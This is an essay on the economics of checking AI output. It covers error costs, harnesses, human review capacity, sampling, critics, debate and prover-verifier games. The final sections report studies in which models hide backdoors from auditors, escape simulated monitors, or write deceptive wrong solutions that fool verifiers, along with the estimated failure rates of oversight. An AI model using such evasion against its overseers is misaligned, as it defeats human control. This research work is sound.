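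The same experiments show why the company needs labels that don't come from the checker. Rajput and colleagues retrained a small model on corrections to the errors that its checker had flagged. Measured by the checker, the error rate among delivered answers stayed at about 3% throughout, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. A company that judged an upgrade by a fall in the number of flags could also underestimate its error rate.

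### How the loss per error changes the choice

The ranking of the four options changes once an error costs more than $500. The last column shows the case where the better model removes only errors the check already caught.

| Loss per missed error | Present model | Better model | Present model with check | Both, 80% caught | Both, 60% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $2,000 | $3,250 | $7,600 | $8,550 | $8,460 |
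| $30 | $9,500 | $7,000 | $9,100 | $9,300 | $9,960 |
| $500 | $150,500 | $77,500 | $37,300 | $23,400 | $38,160 |
| $5,000 | $1,500,500 | $752,500 | $307,300 | $158,400 | $308,160 |

If an error costs less than about $13, the cheap model alone is the best choice. Between $13 and about $50, the better model alone is best, because reviewing the flags costs more than the errors it would prevent. Above about $50, the company should use the check, and whether it should also buy the better model depends on the catch rate.

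Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, use a similar formula that also puts a price on delay and on questions the system declines to answer. They tested models on difficult mathematics questions. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cost 10 to 100 times as much per question as the others. They were still the cheaper choice once an error cost more than 20 cents, if delay cost nothing. (The paper's abstract puts the threshold at one cent.)

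Zellinger and Thomson also tested *cascades*, in which a small model answers first and passes the question to a large one when its confidence is low. Ignoring delay, they found that sending everything to the large model was usually cheaper once an error cost more than 10 cents. They advise anyone automating meaningful work to use the most powerful model available, because errors cost so much more than computing. But a cascade is a way to use the large model less, and they didn't test adding a check to the large model, which is the best option in the invoice example.

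One cascade did beat the large model alone, even when errors cost as much as $10,000. Its first model was Llama 3.1 405B, which was unusually good at judging whether its own answers were right. That model also graded the experiment's answers against the answer key, though Zellinger and Thomson think this made little difference.

A system can also save money by letting its small model decline a question instead of passing it to the large one, since the two tend to fail on the same questions. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) tested this in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*. On average, the rate of declined questions rose by 4.1%, while costs fell by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%. The invoice company would have to add $8 to its costs for each extra invoice that went to a clerk.

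The choice also depends on whose loss L measures. Zellinger and Thomson estimate that an error in a medical diagnosis costs $333, which is a malpractice payout of $500,000 multiplied by a chance of about 1 in 1,500 that the error leads to a lawsuit. This figure covers the doctor's loss but not the patient's, so a hospital that used it would probably spend too little on checking.

### Whether better models will make checks obsolete

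If models keep improving, a company might do better to wait than to build anything. The best-known argument of this kind is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton says that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, so they build in what they know to get a quick improvement. Then computing gets cheaper and a general method does better. In chess, for example, most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search.

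The invoice company's equivalent would be the instructions, tools and procedures it writes to make up for the weaknesses of this year's model. Developers call these the model's *harness* or *scaffold*, which can include checks. A developer at Anthropic, who built a harness for writing whole applications, found that newer models made parts of it unnecessary. An earlier version had to restart Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a fresh memory during long jobs, because the model began to wrap up its work too soon. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the developer removed the restarts. Opus 4.6 also didn't need the harness to divide the job into short stages.

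The harness also had a separate evaluator, a second agent that clicked through the finished application and reported faults. With Opus 4.6, the developer concluded that the evaluator was unnecessary overhead on tasks the model could already do well alone, but still useful on harder ones. In a four-hour run that cost $124, the model built a music program, and the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record.

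According to the cost formula, if the catch rate stays at 80%, the invoice check pays for itself until the model's error rate falls below about 0.13%. Starting from 3%, that would take five upgrades that each halved the error rate. If the catch rate had fallen to 40% by then, four would be enough. Better models could well make this check not worth its cost eventually, but the company would lose a great deal of money by dropping it now.

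Checks also differ from the structures that Sutton criticizes. Nielsen's notes on the essay describe the general methods that keep succeeding as, above all, search and learning. Both need some way to tell a good result from a bad one. A chess program can search millions of positions only because the rules define checkmate, and developers train models on tasks that a program can mark. The three-way match similarly specifies what a wrong payment looks like, without prescribing how the model should read an invoice.

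Another reply is that the invoice company needs an outside check however good the model becomes. The company can't inspect the provider's training data, and the provider makes money by selling the model. A more capable model may make fewer errors, but the company has only the provider's word for that until someone independent measures them.

This is a good reason to have independent evidence, but not to check every output. Once errors are rare enough, the company could stop checking each invoice and have someone label a random sample every month. A check from the same provider wouldn't give the company independent evidence, even if it caught a lot of errors.

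### Experiments that change the model or the harness

Several recent studies keep the model fixed and change the harness, or do the reverse. Most use coding tasks, and they usually compare whole harnesses, so they test the argument about added structure more directly than they test the value of checks.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports tests of seven models in three widely used coding harnesses, with runs repeated under identical conditions. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, switching harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as running the same harness again. Switching model changed 26%. The weakest model solved 10 to 15 of the tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 whichever harness it used.

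Some pairings of model and harness did make a difference. The harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with one model, but 14 points above one of them with another model. OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit, which may explain the lower scores.

The harness affected cost more than it affected success. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that could easily be chance. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar pattern for three other models on 642 tasks. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in outcomes and the harness 0.3%, but one model used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

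Coding agents with similar pass rates can differ in token use and in how they fail, and both matter to a buyer. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Pass rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. OpenHands-SDK delivered a plausible but wrong solution in 14 of its 100 runs. By Vats and Golev's classification, the other two harnesses never did, because they gave up or ran out of time instead. Giving up usually costs the buyer much less than a wrong answer.

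Other studies found larger effects on scores. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), Starace published his hypotheses in advance and compared three harnesses on general assistant tasks. According to *Mingbird* (2026), he found that the same model's score varied by up to 28 points between harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) suggests that the harness matters more on some tests than on others. Models ranked in much the same order under different harnesses on one test, but in very different orders on another.

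The effect may also shrink as models improve, as one would expect from Sutton's argument. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), collected coding scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, they ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The ranges are only roughly comparable, because the survey lists six harnesses for 3.5 Sonnet but three for the Opus models. In one harness, replacing 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%.

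### Experiments that add a check

Adding a check to an unchanged model has often helped more than swapping one harness for another. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) describes small critic models that comment on a coding agent's work as it proceeds. With these critics, six agents solved between 5.6 and 16.0 percentage points more of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Most of the gain came from training the critics for the job, so a buyer can't expect the same from an ordinary model told to find faults.

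In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, Dastidar (2026) measures the effect of checking separately from the rest of Leni, his company's AI business analyst. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 alone scored 80.25%, according to a public leaderboard, and the full Leni system scored 91.25%. Better instructions and tools accounted for 9.5 points of the gain and the check for only 1.5. The check recalculates the spreadsheet and has a small model compare the results with the task. It caught 8 of 40 errors, 6 of which the system repaired, and raised no false alarms.

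A check that catches only 20% of errors would be worth having if each error costs $500. On the invoices, it would stop 60 errors a month and save $30,000, at a cost of $480 in reviews plus the price of the checker. Dastidar estimates that his small model costs about a tenth as much per call as a leading one.

Spending more on checking doesn't reliably make it more accurate. *VERDICT* (2026) breaks down the cost of a system that answers questions involving images. Generating three answers instead of one tripled the cost, and picking one of the three at random gained only 0.56 points. Having three models score the answers gained another 3.3 points and added only 0.8 times the original cost, because a score takes far fewer tokens than an answer. *Sherlock* (2025) compared checkers on several kinds of task and found that expensive ones were sometimes no more accurate than cheap ones. Extra checks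 could also lower accuracy by introducing conflicting verdicts. In *VReAct* (2026), a small pilot, fixed rules made eight of the nine corrections at no extra running cost.

The evidence on whether checking helps stronger models is mixed. In *Meta-Agent* (2026), removing the checks from a system lowered its score on a reading test by 7.1 points, twice the drop from removing the planning stage. But the system gained little on tests where the model already did well alone, which matches what the Anthropic developer saw. *SAFE* (2026) reports that checking each step against evidence still helped GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These were the strongest models in the study, but they are among their makers' smaller models, and each test had only 100 questions.

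There is also some evidence that the checker should be separate from the model it checks. When Dastidar replaced his small checker with the model that had produced the spreadsheets, the number of tasks rescued fell from six to two. The developer at Anthropic saw agents confidently praise their own mediocre work, and found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of itself. Dastidar ran the swap only once, and his small checker was specially trained as well as separate, so his result can't show whether the training or the separation mattered. He suggests a third test that could show this, using a leading model from another company as the checker.

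## Whether human checking can keep up with the volume

The invoice check still relies on a person. It flags 725 of the 10,000 decisions made each month, and if we assume for illustration that each takes five minutes to review, a clerk needs about 60 hours a month. If cheap AI lets the company handle a million invoices a month, the same check flags 72,500, which would take about 6,000 hours, or 38 clerks working full time. Finding and training those clerks would take longer than buying more computing, which the company can do within minutes.

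### Two costs and four kinds of work

Catalini and colleagues build their theory of the AI economy on this difference. They rank tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. The cost of having AI do task i is

c_A = i / K

where K combines computing power with the knowledge AI can draw on. As K grows, the cost falls towards zero for every task. Companies automate a task once this cost is below w, the wage of the person who would otherwise do it.

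The cost of checking the result is

c_H = w × t / S

The cost of checking a result depends on t, the delay before anyone can tell whether it was right, and S, the checker's experience. A compiler reports a programming error in milliseconds, while a venture capital investment takes years to succeed or fail. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often judge a result without waiting for the outcome. Companies check only if the cost is below B, the most they are willing to pay, which depends partly on their liability.

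The two limits, w and B, divide all work into four zones. The table uses invented numbers to show how 100 tasks might move between these zones as computing gets cheaper, if the number of tasks people can check stays at 40.

| Zone | AI can cheaply do 50 tasks | AI can cheaply do 90 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial: cheap to automate, affordable to check | 30 | 38 |
| Runaway risk: cheap to automate, too costly to check | 20 | 52 |
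| Human artisan: costly to automate, affordable to check | 10 | 2 |
| Pure tacit: costly to automate, too costly to check | 40 | 8 |

AI takes on 40 more tasks, but people can afford to check only eight of them. The share of automated tasks that are too costly to check rises from 40% to 58% because AI takes over the easily checked tasks first. This fits what Catalini and colleagues say about early AI products, which produced chat, images and short pieces of code that people can check in seconds.

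The number of safely automated tasks still grows, from 30 to 38, and in this model cheaper computing alone cannot reduce it. It falls only if people can afford to check fewer tasks than before. Catalini and colleagues think this will happen, because people learn to check work by doing that kind of work themselves. In their model, long-run experience equals the amount of practice divided by the rate at which experience fades. If AI takes over half the practice, experience eventually halves and every check costs twice as much, unless people train on simulated work instead.

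This result depends on how pay changes with experience. In an extension of the model, Catalini and colleagues assume that experts' pay rises faster than their experience, so a check by an expert costs more than one by a novice. Under the same formula, checking then becomes cheaper as experience is lost, whereas the argument about practice implies that it becomes more expensive.

### Letting AI do the checking

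A company could also have AI check the work. In the model, it then pays for whichever check is cheaper, human or AI, and the cost of the AI check falls with the cost of computing, as the cost of production does. Eventually the company can afford to check every task, and the share of work that counts as verified approaches 100%. Catalini and colleagues call this false confidence, because the checker can miss the same errors as the AI that did the work.

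In the invoice service, a clerk who checks a random 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions without making mistakes finds about 30 of the 300 errors. An AI checker that reads all 10,000 and catches 80% of errors finds 240, so the company should use it. But a report that says "100% verified" may mislead a manager into cancelling the clerk's sample, and then nobody will know about the other 60 errors or notice if the checker starts missing more.

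### What the model assumes

Catalini and colleagues take wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing as given. They assume a large penalty for errors that the AI and its checker share, but don't estimate how large it is. They cite other people's data on jobs and AI capabilities but don't test their own model against any.

I find Catalini and colleagues' treatment of delay the most questionable part. Their formula counts the checker's wage for the whole wait. Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and S is 1. A check that takes five minutes costs $8.33. If the outcome of a decision takes five years to appear, checking it costs $1 million at 2,000 working hours a year, even if the expert spends only an afternoon on it. They justify this by saying that the expert remains responsible until the outcome is known. That is reasonable for someone who guarantees the result, but not for someone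 who only gives an opinion.

MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the model, describes the time a person needs to check AI work as fixed by biology, but in the model itself, better records and tools can shorten that time. How far human checking can grow is therefore an empirical question, and software companies have the best data on it so far.

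### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year using AI. He measured output in merged *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

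The company reached its target in the tenth month. The 564 developers with at least three active months went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase. A cautious estimate by He and colleagues puts AI's own effect at 1.46 times, and the rest includes changes that affected the whole company. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level because there were also more developers, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

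The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Combining the human shares with the growth in volume gives these rough numbers for every 100 pull requests in early 2025:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
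| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before and commented on two thirds more. But output grew even faster, and the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold.

This had little visible effect on quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers made up for the missing human ones, or perhaps human reviewers had often found little worth fixing.

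He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly. The merge rate is weak evidence because lenient reviewers approve more changes. Developers undo a change only after someone notices a fault, and the data leave out service failures and code that slowly gets harder to maintain. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so He and colleagues regard its productivity gains as an upper bound.

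### Reviews on public projects

Studies of public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, report very different review rates. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviews that did occur. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Occasional contributors who used AI got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members of the same projects.

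Human review was more common in the projects of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor submitted.

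The rate was much lower for highly automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators. People reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests, down from about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. These contributors received less review than others even before they had agents, so AI can explain only part of the difference.

### From written code to released software

If people limit how fast AI-written code moves forward, the gains from AI should shrink at each stage between writing code and releasing a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from a year earlier. Developers who used every kind of tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made up to 180% more commits (recorded sets of code changes),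 but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other, and 0.25 is low. Take a single stage of production that combines code x and human effort h, with equal weights chosen for illustration:

output = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

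If x and h both start at 1 and the amount of code rises to 2.8 times its starting level, output rises by 24%. With unlimited code, it would rise by 26%. The company can exceed that only by adding people or making them more productive.

The estimate doesn't show that reviewing is the human work in shortest supply, because developers also have to decide what to build and when to release it. Counting releases may also understate progress, since each release can contain more changes than before. Customers may be scarce too. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four marketplaces combined, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

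### How well and how long people check

Checking AI-written code seems to take longer. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more comments but no extra rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger study of 278,790 review conversations, which found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Neither study measured how long reviewers spent reading.

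There is evidence that careful people miss many faults. The experts who reviewed the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified missed faults in at least 82 of them. Catalini and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its software found serious security flaws that experienced auditors had missed for years. Both examples count only missed faults, so they don't show what share people catch.

A company that measures its clerks' catch rate at different speeds can work out how fast they should read. Suppose a clerk catches 90% of errors when she spends five minutes on each invoice and 60% when she spends half as long. In 100 hours she can read 1,200 invoices slowly or 2,400 quickly. If 3% of invoices contain an error, she would catch about 32 errors by reading slowly and 43 by reading quickly. Reading twice as fast finds more errors as long as the catch rate stays above half what it was at the slower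 speed. The quick approvals at the company in He and colleagues' study could have been a sensible use of limited time, but only if the reviewers were still reading the code.

### What a random sample can show

Catalini and colleagues expect companies to stop checking everything and rely on samples instead. The 3/n rule from earlier, which gives the highest plausible error rate after n clean checks, comes from a short calculation. If the error rate is e, the chance that n random checks find no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5%, for 95% confidence, gives

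n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e) ≈ 3/e

| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed, all clean | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |

The formula doesn't include the volume of work, so the company needs the same 3,000 checks whether it handles 10,000 invoices or ten million, as long as it picks the invoices at random. One clerk can do that in about six weeks. People can therefore measure the error rate however much AI produces, even if they can read only a tiny part of it.

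The 250 hours is the best case. If the true error rate is 0.05%, half the rate that the company wants to rule out, a sample of 3,000 still has a 78% chance of containing at least one error. If the clerk finds one error, the company needs about 4,700 checks to reach the same conclusion. If the clerk catches only 80% of errors, the company needs 3,750 checks even when the clerk finds none. The company also has to repeat the checks when the provider changes the model or the invoices change.

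Measuring errors doesn't prevent them. A company that processes a million invoices a month with an error rate of 0.1% makes 1,000 wrong decisions a month, which cost it $500,000. If that is too much, the company needs a better model or a check on every invoice.

### Errors too rare for the sample

A clean sample is weak evidence against errors that are very rare and very expensive. As an invented example, suppose that ordinary errors affect one decision in 1,000 and cost $500 each, while one decision in 100,000 sends $5 million to a fraudster. On average, ordinary errors cost 50 cents a decision and fraud costs $50. Nearly all the expected loss comes from fraud, but a random sample of 3,000 decisions has a 97% chance of containing no fraud. At 10,000 invoices a month, the company would lose $5 million to fraud about every ten months.

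The company can do better by checking every large payment and sampling the rest. If 50 invoices a month are for more than $100,000, a clerk can read all of them in about four hours. This works because the amount is printed on the invoice. It works less well for software, where a two-line change can open a security hole, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its risk.

Sampling also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. A fraudster who finds a kind of invoice that the model always approves will send more of that kind, and last month's clean sample can't rule this out. Sampling doesn't help with results that take years to judge, such as ten-year forecasts, because a clerk can't yet tell whether the ones she samples are right.

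### A short answer and a long argument

Sampling is also a poor way to check a single long argument, because one wrong step can invalidate it. If a proof has 3,000 steps and one fatal error, checking a random 10% of the steps has only a 10% chance of finding the error. The form of an AI system's output therefore matters as much as the amount. Two mathematical results from 2026 show how much the form can vary.

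Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed the Jacobian conjecture in 1939. Under this conjecture, if a function built from polynomials has a Jacobian determinant (a quantity calculated from its derivatives) equal to the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial function can reverse it. A single function that meets the condition but sends two different inputs to the same output would disprove the conjecture. A computer can check such a function by calculating the determinant and comparing the outputs, no matter how someone found the function.

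During the World Cup final in July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted such a function, which he had found with the company's model Fable 5. It was 216 characters long, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified it by the time Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning.

The second result was about the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this number grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The disproof has to cover larger and larger sets of points, because a single arrangement can't settle a claim about growth. So although Quanta Magazine calls this result a counterexample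 too, mathematicians have to follow an argument to check it, and the argument used ideas from a distant part of mathematics.

Within weeks, mathematicians had substantially improved the result. They had to understand the argument before they could build on it, which nobody needed to do to confirm the 216 characters. Those weeks are not a measure of how long it took to check the original proof.

Catalini and colleagues list new mathematical proofs among the things people can easily verify, because checking an answer doesn't require knowing how the AI found it. The Jacobian result is a good example. For longer arguments, a formal proof in Lean can automate much of the checking, but people still have to make sense of the result.

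According to The Decoder, the mathematician Terence Tao said at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that if AI takes over much of research, mathematicians can't concentrate only on solving as many problems as possible. He said they also have to check proofs, explain them clearly and make sure other mathematicians understand them. If an expert needed a week (an invented figure) to absorb each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, one person would need about 15 years to get through them, even if every proof was correct.

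For some buyers this doesn't matter. The invoice company needs the right decision and has no reason to study how the model reached it.

Software companies are closer to the mathematicians' position because their developers have to keep changing the code for years. He and colleagues note that code review spreads knowledge as well as finding defects. The changes that no person reviewed at the company they studied may all have been correct, but if one fails in two years, the developer who repairs it may be the first person to read it.

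## Whether checkers can judge systems more capable than themselves

Even a company with enough reviewers has a problem if the model gets better at the work than they are. People can often check work they couldn't have done themselves, depending on the kind of work.

### When checking is easier than producing

Suppose a customer sends a supplier $48,213.07 without saying which of its 20 open invoices the payment covers. Finding a set that adds up to this amount could require trying about a million combinations (2²⁰). Checking a proposed set only requires adding up the invoices, however capable the system that found it.

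*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) traces the difference to the cost of search. Anyone with a checker can also produce answers, by proposing candidates and testing each one, so producing is harder only because of the searching. (Whether a clever method can always avoid that search is the P versus NP question, a famous unsolved problem in computer science.)

Some checks also require a search. To compare two experiment designs, a checker has to think of ways the evidence could mislead, and some questions stay open until somebody runs both experiments. In *Tampered ML* (2026), leading models compared pairs of machine-learning experiment designs that differed by one planted flaw. They often missed the flaw, and the order of the designs affected their choice. They also favoured specific, conventional procedures even when those procedures contained the flaw. If a more capable model writes more detailed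 and conventional-looking designs, a checker with this preference could approve more of its flawed ones.

As the cost comparison showed, a buyer who relies on a check benefits from a better model only if the catch rate doesn't fall too far. For example, if the error rate halves, fewer errors get through unless the share the checker misses at least doubles. Human checkers have to meet this condition with roughly constant ability, while AI checkers may improve along with the models they check.

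Evidence is mixed on whether models are better at checking work than producing it. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models solved open-ended problems in advanced mathematics and then judged their own solutions step by step. They judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, but this shows only that they did better than approving every step, which would have scored exactly the share written correctly. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one experiment that found no advantage for checking on factual questions, but argues that the advantage can exist for facts too. It may well be smaller for facts, because recognising someone's correct birthday takes much the same knowledge as recalling it.

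### Models that write critiques

Since a specific objection is often quick to confirm or dismiss, a capable model can search for flaws and leave a person to judge what it finds. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to do this for computer code:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug.
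2. The model wrote several critiques of the code, quoting the lines it objected to.
3. The contractors ranked the critiques, already knowing where the inserted bugs were.
4. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques that it would rank highly.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent 50 minutes on each piece of code. However, it reported more nonexistent bugs than they did. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

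McAleese and colleagues also tried the critic on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that one person had already rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave such a low rating 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and in about three in four of those cases the contractors didn't agree that the problem was that serious. The code samples in the study were short, and the bugs people inserted into them may differ from the ones models make.

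More recent work uses critiques from a weak model to train a stronger one. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the stronger model revises its answer after reading a critique, and training uses the critique only if it is relevant and the revised answer is right. Applying this filter requires knowing the right answer, so it can't be used without changes on questions nobody can answer yet.

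### Debate between two models

A critic can mislead the judge by inventing a fault, so debate gives the other side a chance to reply. In the version that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for different answers and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, picks the winner. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose.

In early experiments, debate helped judges mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Some of that benefit came from the debaters showing the judge evidence from the text, as when a model quotes a contract clause that a clerk hasn't read. When the judge could see everything, debate didn't consistently lead to better answers than the judge gave alone.

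Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people without specialist knowledge. Each person chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

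The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is low for a choice between two statements. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, 38 of whom were right before the debate and 53 after it. With a group that small, 57.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing. A weighted vote of several people's judgments worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Using more AI judges didn't significantly help.

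In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) give a possible reason for such differences. They tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming and logic problems whose answers a program could check. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer, and another could agree or object. In three pairings, this made the judge clearly more accurate than hearing only the proposer's defence did, raising the catch rate by 7 to 10 percentage points with little change in the false alarm rate. In the other two, the judge did no better. At an error rate of 3%, an eight-point rise in the catch rate would cut the invoice company's missed errors from 60 to 36 a month.

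Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the invoice company could cheaply run the same test on its own critic and judge, using labelled invoices. Further rounds made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit at a lower cost.

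Despite all this research, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

### Explanations that a weaker checker can follow

A model can also learn to write answers that are easier to check. In a *prover-verifier game*, a large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In a separate role, it also learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts, which give the verifier harder examples to learn from in the next round.

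Kirchner and colleagues tried this on school mathematics in 2024. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the training also made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure. But *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports that the resulting model got 60% of problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. The more readable model therefore made twice as many errors, so a buyer would benefit from choosing it only if the share of errors the checker missed was less than half what it would be with the other model.

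*Mitigating Legibility Tax* proposes using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form that the verifier can check. The paper reports stable training with no loss of accuracy. The rewritten version has to stay faithful to the original, which did not happen with the two versions of the Navier–Stokes proof.

Even when a solution is readable, the reader must be competent to check it. Mathematical guarantees for this kind of exchange usually assume that the verifier carries out each check correctly, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that people can get even a prescribed check wrong.

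### Rating the overseer and the overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play games in which one side, the Guard, tries to detect or stop what the other, the Houdini, is doing. Each model got two Elo ratings, the kind chess players have, one for each role. A Guard with rating G beats a Houdini with rating H with probability

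1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the Guard wins half the time. It wins 24% of the time if it is 200 points behind and 9% if it is 400 points behind.

Engels and colleagues then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They expect skill at a game to stay flat until a model can play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off when nothing is left to learn.

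They also studied *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. This makes each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. For example, suppose a game favours the Guard by 400 points when both players are equally capable, and the system to oversee is 400 points more capable than the first Guard. Oversight then succeeds 50% of the time with one step, 58% with two and 56% with three, so two steps are best.

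With the best number of steps for each game, they estimated these success rates for a system 400 points above the first overseer:

| Game | The Guard's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers have to identify the one secret enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge has to pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor has to spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
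| Wargames | A monitor has to stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate appears to have by far the highest success rate, but a judge who picked sides at random would succeed half the time. The rates are also estimates from lines fitted to the game results, because nobody ran the actual chains of oversight. The estimates generally fall further as the capability gap between the checker and the system widens.

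The results may not apply outside the games. The researchers told the models to deceive, and a model that learned to deceive in training might behave differently. The backdoors only had to get past automated tests and were often obvious to people, and role-playing an escape is much easier than carrying one out. The fitted lines also assume that skill keeps rising at the same rate. The invoice company's case also differs, because its model has no incentive to hide most of its errors.

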